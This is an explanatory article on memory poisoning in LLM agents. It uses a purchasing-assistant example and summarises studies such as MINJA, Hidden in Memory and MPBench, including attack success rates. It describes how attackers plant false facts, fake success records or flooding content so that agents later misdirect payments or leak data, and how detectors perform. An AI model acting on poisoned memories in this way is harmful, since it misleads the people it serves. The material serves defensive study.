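# Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents Through Repetition, Salience and Fabricated Success

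## How an LLM agent stores and recalls memories

A large language model (LLM) has fixed weights after training, so it can use information from an earlier conversation only if a program adds that information to its input. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. Developers who want an agent to build on earlier work give it a persistent memory, which is information that the agent stores outside the model and can use in later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes this memory to hold or select content that steers the agent's later behaviour. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a text so that the model follows them when it reads the text.

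After months of growth, an agent's memory holds far more than a model can usefully read at once, so memory systems use quantities called ranking signals to select which memories to keep, recall or prefer. Possible signals include how often a claim has come up, how important an event seemed, how many links a record has to other records, and whether a past action succeeded. These are sensible ways to estimate what will be useful, but none of them measures whether a memory is true. An attacker who can raise these signals can therefore give planted content more weight than its evidence warrants.

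An LLM agent might work as a firm's purchasing assistant, reading suppliers' emails and invoices, placing orders and preparing payments. Its memory records that a supplier called Halden Paper delivers on Tuesdays, that the March order arrived two boxes short, and that invoices above a certain sum need a manager's approval. Then someone emails in Halden's name to say that its bank account has changed and the new number ends in 73.

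### From observation to use

That piece of news passes through four steps before it can lead the agent to move any money. First, the agent observes it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the other three steps: forming a memory, letting it evolve and retrieving from it.

The assistant observes the news when it opens the email. The text is then in the model's context, the material the model reads for the current task, and is lost with that context unless the system saves it. Memories can also come from tool outputs, web pages, messages from other agents and the agent's own comments on its work.

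The next step is writing to memory, where the system decides whether to store a piece of content, possibly after rewriting it. Later sections call this decision write acceptance. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, describes its process in the documentation page *Memory*. After each task, the software extracts separate facts from the task's output and saves them. A language model assigns each fact a category and an importance score unless the developer has supplied them. The email's claim can therefore reach memory only if it appears in the assistant's output. If it does, the stored note may read simply "Halden Paper's account ends in 73". This step can easily lose the fact that somebody claimed this in an email, although CrewAI lets developers attach a source tag to a record.

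Consolidation summarises, merges or generalises stored material into new memories. In CrewAI, when a new record is similar enough to an old one (0.85 by default), a model decides whether to keep, update or delete the old record and whether to insert the new one. At this point the assistant may overwrite the correct account number with the false one. Mem0, an open-source memory library, used to work in a similar way, but its current version only adds memories. It would keep both account numbers, and the choice between them would happen at retrieval. Mem0's developers report that the redesign, which also changed the search method, raised scores from 67.8 to 93.4 on LongMemEval, a benchmark that measures how well a system recalls what users told it, with no attacker present.

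Three weeks later an invoice from Halden arrives. The system searches its memory, copies the best matches into the prompt, and the model decides what to do. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, puts the cycle into two lines:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the record of everything that happened in that session, and $U$ is the system's procedure for writing and merging memories. In the second line, $x_t$ is the user's new request, $\rho$ is the search, and $c_t$ is what the search returns. Since the search reads $M_{t-1}$, an email that arrives in session 5 can influence the agent through memory in session 6 at the earliest, and perhaps not until session 60. The benchmark's attacker alters only an observation, not the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. The agent's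 own writing procedure then adds the poisoned content to memory.

### What the records contain

The assistant's note about Halden's account is a fact. Its record that the March order arrived short is an episode, tied to a time and an occasion. Hu and colleagues treat facts and episodes as ends of a continuum, because systems commonly log episodes first and later condense them into facts.

Other records describe how to do things. The most detailed kind, which the survey calls a case, is the whole sequence of steps from one past task, kept so that the model can imitate it. From several cases a system can derive a workflow, a general routine such as "match the invoice to the order, check the account, request approval, pay". A learned skill is executable. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working code in a growing library and calls it again later. An attacker's gain depends on the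 kind of record poisoned. A false fact about Halden misdirects Halden's payments, while a workflow that leaves out the account check exposes payments to every supplier.

Graph memory can organise records of any of these kinds. It stores facts as links between entities, so Halden Paper is linked to its account, its orders and the manager who approves its invoices. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that a search over facts usually starts from an entity and follows its relations outward, while a graph of experiences preserves how episodes connect. Some designs also distinguish facts from beliefs. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) presents a system with separate networks for objective information, subjective beliefs and synthesised summaries, and it places every extracted fact in exactly one of them. This division helps only if the system sorts records correctly,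 because an attacker's assertion looks more reliable when it is stored as objective information.

### Similarity, keywords and the top k

Most agents search by meaning. A model called an embedder turns each memory into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things receive vectors that point in similar directions. The system embeds the query too and compares the directions by cosine similarity:

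$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

A question about paying Halden will score high against "Halden Paper's account ends in 73" even if the two share few words. Keyword search is useful when the exact string matters, as with an invoice number. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a record higher for containing the query's words, gives rare words more weight, adds less for each repetition of a word, and adjusts for the record's length.

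Many systems search by both meaning and keyword, then merge the results. OpenSearch's *Hybrid Search Agentic Memory API* rescales the two sets of scores to a common range and takes a weighted average. Mem0 picks candidates by meaning alone, and keyword matches can only move them up the list.

The system then keeps the *k* highest-ranked records, where *k* is a small number. Zep, a company that sells graph memory for agents, returns at most 10 results by default. Hu and colleagues list a fixed *k* as a source of noise, because the search returns *k* records even when nothing in the store is very useful. A false record can also reach the model without meeting any minimum score, as long as it ranks above competing records on the same topic.

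### The scoring rule from *Generative Agents*

Similarity alone ignores when something happened and whether it mattered. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated village whose inhabitants were LLM agents, and gave each of them a log of observations with this rule for choosing among them:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

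Relevance is the cosine similarity just described. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of village time since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about 138 hours. Each retrieval resets recency to 1, which makes a recalled memory easier to recall again. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory first enters the log, based on a prompt to rate how poignant the event is. For example, it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking somebody out on a date an 8. The model rates the text it is given, and no step checks whether the event took place.

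Before adding, the system rescales each quantity so that the highest value among the memories becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. The weights $\alpha$ were all 1. Some invented numbers for the purchasing assistant show how the sum behaves when Halden's invoice comes in:

| Memory | Hours since last recall | Importance | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's account ends in 20, confirmed by phone | 200 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
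| A payment to Halden's old account went missing and nearly cost the firm its contract; the new account ends in 73 | 200 | 9 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| The office reordered toner | 20 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The dramatic record scores higher than the confirmed one, 1.80 to 1.25, although the confirmed one is closer to the question. If the dramatic record had an importance of 3 instead of 9, the confirmed record would score higher, 2.00 to 1.80. The rescaling causes this entire change. The dramatic record scores 1.80 in both cases because no record has a higher importance, so its own is rescaled to 1. Rating it 9 lowers the confirmed record's rescaled importance from 1 to 0.25, which reduces that record's score from 2.00 to 1.25.

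This rule is well known, but it is less clear how widely current systems still follow it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) states that most retrieval-based memories use it. Research on simulated societies still does. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), for example, gives every memory an importance score estimated by a model and retrieves by a weighted rule. CrewAI also uses all three terms, with weights that the developer can set, but it measures recency from the age of the record, so recalling a memory does not raise its later score. Mem0 combines similarity, keywords and shared entities, and its guide lists neither importance nor recency among the signals. Zep merges ranked lists by default. The system in *Hindsight is 20/20* runs four searches in parallel, then uses another model to reorder the results. The three-part sum is therefore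 common and useful to study, but an attack that relies on inflated importance will not work on every product.

### Where repetition, importance, links and success come in

The village rule has no term for repetition, and some software removes duplicates. If a developer saves the same sentence to CrewAI three times, only one record remains. Repetition can still affect recall in other ways. Zep's open-source library Graphiti offers an optional ranking by "episode mentions", which its guide describes as based on frequency. Some systems also delete the records they retrieve least. Even without a counter, the model can treat frequency as a sign of importance when it reads the search results. Park and colleagues asked one villager, Klaus, whom he would choose to spend an hour with. Working from raw observations, the agent picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus often passed in the corridor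 but hardly knew.

Importance raises a memory's rank and, in the village system, also triggers consolidation. Agents stop to reflect once the importance scores of recent events total more than 150. The model then looks at the 100 latest records, proposes three questions about them, retrieves memories relevant to each question and writes general conclusions back into the log, with pointers to the supporting records. Reflection corrected the mistake about Wolfgang, and Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. However, this trigger also means that a few striking events can lead an agent to write general rules.

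When memory is stored as a graph, the links between records can affect which ones the agent recalls. Zep's *Searching the Graph* describes an option that ranks facts higher the closer they are to a chosen entity, so a record attached directly to Halden Paper outranks one several steps away. Other systems find the best-matching records first and then add their neighbours, or spread scores across the whole graph with PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages. Mem0's open-source version has dropped its graph store but still ranks memories higher if they name the same entities as the query.

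Records of success mostly affect what an agent remembers about how to do tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, the agent ExpeL keeps its successful attempts as examples to copy, and Memento learns to predict how likely a record is to contribute to a correct answer. Other systems gradually turn repeated successes into skills. All of them depend on an outcome signal, which is a label, score or report indicating whether an action worked. That signal can be weak in purchasing, where a bank's message that a transfer went through shows that the money left the firm's account, but not that Halden received it.

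### Stored, recalled, believed

A false record in the store has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. It may never do so, because better matches fill the available places or the search covers another part of the memory. Some agents decide when to search and may not search at all. Even if the assistant retrieves the record, the model may not rely on it. For example, the retrieved records might include both account numbers and show that somebody confirmed one of them by phone, and the assistant might then check with the manager. Later sections use the term *retrieval influence* for the effect a piece of content has on which memories an agent retrieves and on what it then does.

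In *AgentPoison*, an early attack on agent memory, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a handful of false examples in the stores of three agents, which drove a car, answered questions and handled health records. They tuned a short trigger phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve the planted examples, while other requests were almost unaffected. The agents retrieved the false examples in 82% of cases, but the attack succeeded from end to end in only 63%. The abstract's average success rate of "> 80%" is much closer to the retrieval rate than to the end-to-end rate. The set-up also favoured the attacker by assuming direct write access to part of the store and a trigger in the user's request. An outsider who can only email the purchasing assistant would first have to get it to store the false examples.

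In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to trace what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an agent's decision from what justifies it. They point out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. A log showing that the assistant consulted its memory before paying account 73 would establish where the number came from, but even a complete log might not show whether anyone had good reason to store it there.

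## How memory poisoning differs from one-off prompt injection

In a one-off prompt injection, an attacker could email the purchasing assistant an instruction to pay an invoice at once into the account ending in 73. If the assistant follows the instruction, money leaves the firm in that session. If it does not, the attack has failed and the attacker has to try again. In memory poisoning, the attacker could instead get the assistant to store a note that Halden Paper's account now ends in 73. No money moves until a genuine invoice arrives three weeks later and the assistant pays it into that account.

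An injected instruction works only while it remains in the model's context. With memory poisoning, one email can misdirect every later payment to Halden, and the attacker doesn't need to be present when this happens. A cautious model can treat an instruction in an email as outside text, but the stored note reaches it as the assistant's own memory, perhaps with no trace of the email.

The note can also gain influence in the weeks in between. The system may merge it with other notes, link it to Halden's orders or make it easier to recall each time it comes up. The note can lose influence too, such as when an employee corrects it. *PerMIT* (2026), a proposal for securing agent memory, calls the defining risk temporal and argues that defences that examine one turn at a time are not enough.

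A prompt injection can take effect after a delay without becoming memory poisoning. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, includes attacks in which the agent reads an injected instruction, continues its task and follows the instruction several steps later. These are still prompt injections because the instruction stays in context throughout.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) applies this distinction in an experiment with four sessions. In the first, the agent read a planted document and saved its rule about copying emails to an outside address. The second and third sessions were ordinary. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The software erased the conversation history between sessions. Otherwise, the agent could have found the rule in the old conversation, which Leong counts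 as ordinary prompt injection over a long context.

### An injected instruction can write a memory

Prompt injection is a way of controlling a model, while memory poisoning is a result in the memory store, so an attack is both if an injected instruction makes the agent save something. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of personal agents that process email, describes such an attack, in which the attacker uses an injection to turn short-lived text into lasting influence and tries to keep the user from noticing.

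A prompt injection can trigger an immediate payment without involving memory, and memory poisoning does not require an instruction. The email about Halden's account merely states something false, which software that extracts facts from the assistant's output may store. A filter that looks for commands is likely to miss such an email. This is consistent with the finding in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Some attacks do not need a planted document. The attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) plants its record in one interaction with the agent and targets later questions on a broad topic. The paper contrasts it with MINJA, an earlier attack that needs several interactions and responds to a particular term.

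### Three cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose the assistant can search a folder of supplier contracts that the purchasing department maintains, and an attacker adds a fake contract with a false account number. The contract could mislead the assistant for months, just as a false memory could. But persistent memory is information that the agent itself stores, so this attack poisons a document collection rather than the assistant's memory. It becomes memory poisoning once the assistant copies the false account number into its notes.

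Deleting the note does little good while the contract remains. Leong removed the tool that agents used to recall stored facts, which stopped the attack on eight of nine locally run models. But three models on a cloud service found the rule again in the planted documents and sent the email in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

An honest mistake can enter memory and cause harm in the same way. If a clerk at Halden mistypes the account number, the assistant may store the wrong number, recall it and send the money to a stranger. This is not memory poisoning, since nobody tried to steer the agent. *PerMIT* notes that memory shared between users can contaminate their work without any adversary. A defence that looks for hostile text would miss the clerk's email, but phoning to confirm every changed account would catch both the mistake and the attack.

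In the last case, the attacker submits only true statements. Halden delivers on Tuesdays, and the attacker repeats this in new wordings until these notes fill the search results and push out the account number confirmed by phone. This is still memory poisoning because the attacker has controlled which content the agent retrieves from memory, even though checking each record would find nothing false.

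### A chain of three probabilities

A planted memory affects a task only if the system writes it, retrieves it for that task and acts on it:

$$P(\text{effect on a task}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant stores the note about account 73 with probability 0.9 and, if it later retrieves the note, acts on it with probability 0.8. A request to pay Halden is closely related to the note, so the search finds it with probability 0.95, and the chance that the note affects the task is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684. For a distant task, such as booking a courier, the search might find the note with probability only 0.15, which lowers the chance to 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.108. Even this is an overestimate, because a model is usually less likely to act on a memory that has little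 to do with the task.

Ranking signals can change each of these factors, but they can't raise a factor much if it is already high. For the Halden payment, they can raise the chance of retrieval by no more than about a twentieth, but for the courier booking they could raise it more than sixfold. If a dramatic story about a missing payment raised the note's importance enough to lift this chance from 0.15 to 0.5, the chance of an effect would rise from 0.108 to 0.36. Links in a graph could also make retrieval more likely, because the system would retrieve the note whenever it retrieved one of the note's neighbours.

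Repetition can raise the chance that a note is written to memory. If each email independently had a 0.3 chance of producing a stored note, three emails would have a 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 chance of producing at least one. The model may also treat several copies in the prompt as agreement, which would make it more likely to act on them. False reports of success mainly affect action. A record that earlier payments to account 73 went through could make the model more likely to send another. If this raised the last factor from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of the Halden payment would rise from 0.684 to 0.812.

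The formula covers a single task, but a stored note can affect many tasks. If the tasks were independent once the note was in memory, the probability of at least one effect over ten distant tasks would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.88¹⁰), or about 0.65. That is nearly the probability for a single payment to Halden.

### The sleeper memory poisoning study

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three factors separately. In their study, the attacker controls a document, web page or email that a user asks an assistant to work on, but cannot see or edit the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker plants text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about its user, such as a favourite brand or a wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers call this a sleeper attack because the memory can lie dormant until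 the assistant retrieves it for a later task.

The researchers developed one reusable text pattern that could carry any target memory. The same language model proposed versions of the pattern and criticised the failures, using documents that the researchers kept out of the final test. That test had 700 pairs of a document and a target memory, with documents from 15 sources such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200 what an agent does with its tools.

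The researchers tried two memory designs on six models. In one, the model saves memories itself with a tool. In the other, a separate manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep. They counted a write only if another model judged that the stored memory preserved the attacker's meaning. The write rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Conversation goals, model saves | Conversation goals, manager saves | Action goals, model saves | Action goals, manager saves |
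|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

A separate manager lowers the rates because the assistant must first include the false content in its reply, and the manager must then extract it. GPT-5.4 saved the content in 97.5% of trials when the planted text openly asked for it to be saved, but in 8.3% when the text only mentioned it in passing. Writing to memory in this study is therefore largely a prompt injection, and the same assistants might save a new account number much less often if an email merely stated it.

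A model's write rate also depends on the software around it. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.5 wrote the false memory 97% of the time when the system prompt, memory tool and document display were in the style of OpenAI's products, but only 3% of the time when they were in the style of Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 36% in the Anthropic-style set-up to 77% in the OpenAI-style one. The effects of defensive prompts varied too. With a general warning, GPT-5.4's write rate on conversation goals was still 96.8%, while an automatically optimised warning cut it to zero. The optimised warning also lowered Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but an attack tuned against that warning raised it to 64.6%.

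#### Retrieval and use

To study the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the target memories into new sessions from which they had removed the document. Half of the new tasks were related to the memory and half were distant from it. A small language model chose which memories to retrieve. The researchers then measured use separately, with the poisoned memory already in the model's context. Across the six models, the rates were:

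| Stage | Related task | Distant task |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation goals: retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation goals: acted on, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Action goals: retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Action goals: acted on, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Distance from the task therefore lowers both retrieval and use. However, the low retrieval rates depend on having a model select the memories. When the system instead searched 40 to 60 memories by embedding, it retrieved conversation memories for distant tasks 34–44% of the time if it returned 15 records, and 3–6% if it returned five. It retrieved action memories for distant tasks at least 98% of the time even when it returned only five records, which the researchers attribute to how closely requests to agents resemble the planted operating instructions. Some assistants put every memory in context, which makes retrieval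 certain.

The 60–89% range is the share of successful retrievals that led to the attacker's action on related tasks. The abstract in the *Hidden in Memory* paper omits the restriction to related tasks, and the introduction calls the range a retrieval rate. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, calls it a share of successful injections. Across related and distant tasks combined, agents acted on the memory in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

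Whether an agent uses a poisoned memory also depends on what the user asks for. In Leong's four-session experiment, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent data to the attacker in 40 runs each when the user asked only for a draft. When the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, they sent data to the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. The draft test produced no leaks mostly because these models seldom sent any email.

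#### End-to-end rates and deployed assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed single attacks through the whole chain for five of the models. For action goals and related tasks, with a model selecting the memories, they found these percentages:

| Model | Written | Retrieved, given written | Acted on, given retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 |
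| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's total is low entirely because of the writing stage, where it saved only 3 of 100 planted memories. It then retrieved and acted on all three. On related tasks, the end-to-end rates for conversation goals ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%. On distant tasks, the rates were at most 1.0% for conversation goals and 5.0% for action goals, although the researchers estimate a rate of up to 27.5% for action goals in a system that searches by embeddings.

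For GPT-5.4 and related action goals, the separate stage rates are 97.0%, 98% and 83%. Multiplying them gives 79%, well above the 63.0% found for complete attacks. Most of the gap is due to the write rate, which was lower in the end-to-end analysis, at 81.0%.

The tests on public products checked only whether a false memory was saved, using 25 cases per product chosen from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The memory was saved in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini, which sometimes reported saving a memory when none was visible. These results show that laboratory successes often carry over to real products, but they do not show the products' overall write rates or what the assistants would later do with the memories. The study also used only one hostile document per session, so it did not measure how much repeated exposure would add.

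### Telling the two apart from tool-call logs

An injected instruction is already in the model's context, but the agent may need a tool call to fetch a stored one, so the log of tool calls might show which attack took place. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), Leong tested this with detectors that use the names and order of tool calls but not their content. The simplest one flags any run in which the agent recalls a stored fact before sending an email. On 2,520 runs from the four-session experiment, it flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and 40 of 601 unsuccessful ones.

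Leong then ran 20 attacks that put the attacker's rule directly in the prompt. All 20 succeeded, and a trained version of the detector flagged only the seven in which the agent still looked something up in memory. This is the expected difference between the two attacks, but the sample is small, and nobody else can recompute the result because the released data do not include the raw log.

The larger difficulty is that agents also consult memory for legitimate reasons. The purchasing assistant might look up Halden's contact address before it writes to Halden, and the log would show the same pattern. Across 13 models, the rule raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4 alarms in 100 would be genuine. With an added check on the recipient, the rule still flagged 45% of legitimate external business emails. Leong has withdrawn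 earlier statements that the detector should be used as a first filter and that recalling a memory before sending a message implies memory poisoning.

The absence of a recall is stronger evidence of how the content reached the agent, but it is not conclusive either. The instruction may have been in the prompt, or the memory software may have retrieved a record and inserted it without a logged call. Leong tested this with GPT-4.1 on a memory of past cases modelled on MINJA. The retrieval appeared in the log for all 80 successful attacks in which the agent used a tool to fetch the record, and for none of the 141 in which the software inserted it.

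Another test covered attacks that persist gradually, through a window of recent records that the software carries from one session to the next. The log showed the retrieval in all 36 successful attacks with a tool and in none of the 16 without one, though those 16 came from only five test configurations. An operator could fill this gap by logging the software's own retrievals, but harmless lookups would still cause false alarms.

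Other detectors examine more of the sequence or the memories themselves. *DriftNet* (2026) trains a model on whole sequences of steps from *AgentDrift*, where a simple classifier using surface features had caught only 23.1% of attacks with delayed execution. The training data was generated by a language model and covers only prompt injection. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour. The direct method is to rerun the task once for each memory, leaving that memory out, so ten memories require ten reruns. This could identify the note about account 73 as the cause of a payment, but the result would be the same if the note came from the clerk's typing error.

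## How false content is accepted into memory

An agent deciding what to store can err by storing a claim without good reason or by discarding one it will need later. The purchasing assistant should remember the account ending in 73 if Halden Paper really has changed banks, but not if the email is a fraud. A stricter storage rule keeps out more false claims but also loses more true ones.

Both errors occur without an attacker. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared what memory systems stored from long constructed conversations with annotated lists of what they should have stored. In one example, a user says a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike of the birds, but the system stores "dislikes parrots". *HaluMem* found that such mistakes build up as systems extract and update memories, then carry over into answers.

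### What triggers a write

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four routes into memory, which it calls write channels:

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
| System prompt | Content that seems to fit a standing policy, such as saving important facts | The model's reading of that policy |
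| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summary prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task that looks reusable, such as a new workflow | The model's judgement of what to keep |

The email about account 73 could enter memory because it contains a request for the assistant to save the number, because the number fits a policy of saving supplier details, or because the email is still in context when the software writes a summary.

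The paper also lists nine vulnerabilities in three groups. Two concern the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two concern the prompts, which contain vague policies on what to save and summarising instructions that do not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The other five concern the surrounding software. It mixes text from every source in one context, stores what the model chooses to save without checking it, and creates new skills without checking them. Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, because long inputs fill the context. Some agents also refine a skill after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, so later versions build on a false step.

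The same researchers built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, another model judged whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction, either word for word or in paraphrase. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar criterion, because memory software often summarises, filters or rewrites its inputs. MPBench then opens a new session with a related request and checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted content. The results, in percent, were:

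| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: reflected later, if written | HERMES: written | HERMES: reflected later, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save something | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repeated claim that enters through compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
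| False record of a past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| False step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

Multiplying the two rates shows that a plausible false fact, such as a new account number, affected the later response in about 27% of all attempts on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw. Both agents used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their software. HERMES saves content more readily, condenses its memory after 2,200 characters, and loads its memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw recalls memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The researchers did not vary these features one at a time, so the results do not show how much each contributes.

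The researchers conclude that OpenClaw is more vulnerable to attacks with obvious signs, such as commands. The results only partly support this, because OpenClaw saved false records of past success more often than direct commands. The researchers also simplified the tests of email, Slack and web browsing. They pasted the hostile text into the prompt, labelled it as external data and told the agent not to trust it, whereas a deployed agent would fetch the text with a tool.

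### Records that the agent writes itself

An attacker can also get an agent to write the false record as an account of its own work. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the answers. The attack assumes that all users share one memory. Each record pairs a past query with the agent's reasoning, and for each new query the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records as examples to imitate.

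An attacker might want the agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The attacker's first queries include extra text that leads the agent to reason from the first patient to the second, and the agent stores that reasoning. The attacker includes less and less of this text in later queries, because the agent now retrieves and imitates its own earlier records. Eventually the memory holds ordinary-looking questions about the first patient, followed by false reasoning in the agent's own words. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records and tends to repeat the reasoning.

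In these 2025 experiments, the agents produced the false reasoning for an average of 98.2% of the attacker's queries, and then repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent. The healthcare and question-answering agents stored every record without screening it. The shopping agent stored only tasks that the user judged successful, but this offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

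Legitimate records sometimes weakened the attack. When the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients but barely changed for the shopping agent. Success rates were also lower in later tests of MINJA under other conditions, including the one below.

### What extractors keep

Many current systems extract facts from interactions and rewrite them instead of storing the interactions whole. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attacks on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, each holding 2,000 legitimate memories. Mem0 stored the content planted by one of these attacks, MINJA, in only 17% to 53% of attempts, depending on the agent, and the attack then controlled 3% to 14% of the answers. The extractors often dropped parts of the planted text, split it into separate memories or changed its wording,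 and any of these changes could break the attack.

This protection did not stop an attack that the researchers designed to survive extraction. The three systems stored the attack's content in 91% to 100% of attempts, and it controlled 77% to 95% of the targeted answers. When the researchers simply stated the false information in conversation, the systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. The search never retrieved these plain statements for the test queries, but the researchers had designed those queries to activate the more elaborate attack. A question about the same subject as the false statement might well have retrieved it.

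An extractor can therefore remove text that looks irrelevant and still accept a simple falsehood, because it is designed to keep clear factual statements. These storage rates are much higher than OpenClaw's 8.33% for plausible false facts. One likely reason is that Wang and his co-authors planted their statements in conversation, which these memory systems are designed to record, while MPBench placed its false facts in outside material.

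Extractors also discard information that would help an agent judge a claim. The one in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) requires each record to assert one thing about one entity. If somebody says a novel was gripping, it stores only that the person read the novel. It keeps a date and the speaker's name, but a qualifier such as "I think" or "unless the contract says otherwise" could be lost in the same way.

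A summary may omit the detail that would expose an error. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a small model summarised sessions in which an unremarkable rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined a sum of money. When given less space, the model kept names, places and the wrong conclusion but dropped the rule. A second model given the summary repeated the wrong sum in up to 39% of trials, whereas with an empty memory it always declined to answer. Asking the summariser to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer greatly improved the results.

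### How "may be" becomes "is"

Suppose that the purchasing assistant may pay invoices of up to 2,000 without a manager's approval. A clerk then writes in an email, "Someone said the limit may be 5,000." This invented example shows how the remark could change on its way into memory:

| Step | Text | Wording | Visible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email | "Someone said the limit may be 5,000" | Tentative | An unnamed person, through the clerk |
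| The assistant sums up its task | "The clerk heard that the limit may be 5,000" | Tentative | The clerk |
| The extractor saves a separate fact | "The limit may be 5,000" | Tentative | None |
| The system merges it with an older note | "The limit is 5,000" | Certain | None |

When an invoice for 4,200 arrives three weeks later, the assistant finds only the last version and pays without asking the manager. None of the four texts adds a new claim about the limit, but a write can separately change whether a claim exists in memory, how confidently it is worded, and whether its source is still visible. The memory would have to keep both the word "may" and the clerk's name to show that the claim was uncertain and whom to ask about it.

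Kwon (2026) calls this loss factwashing in *FACTWASH* and presents software that compares each memory with its source to find missing doubts, speakers, conditions and dates, among other changes. On Mem0, it flagged five of eight memories based on tentative hearsay, although roughly one in four of its flags on real output is a false alarm.

Factwashing's share of bad memories depends on the source material. In a set of memories that Kwon labelled, it accounted for 55% of the bad memories from conversational hearsay but only 7% of those from business email. In one labelled collection, 27 of 29 bad memories instead contained something that the source did not support. The purchasing assistant mostly reads business email, so its extractor may add unsupported details more often than it drops words like "may".

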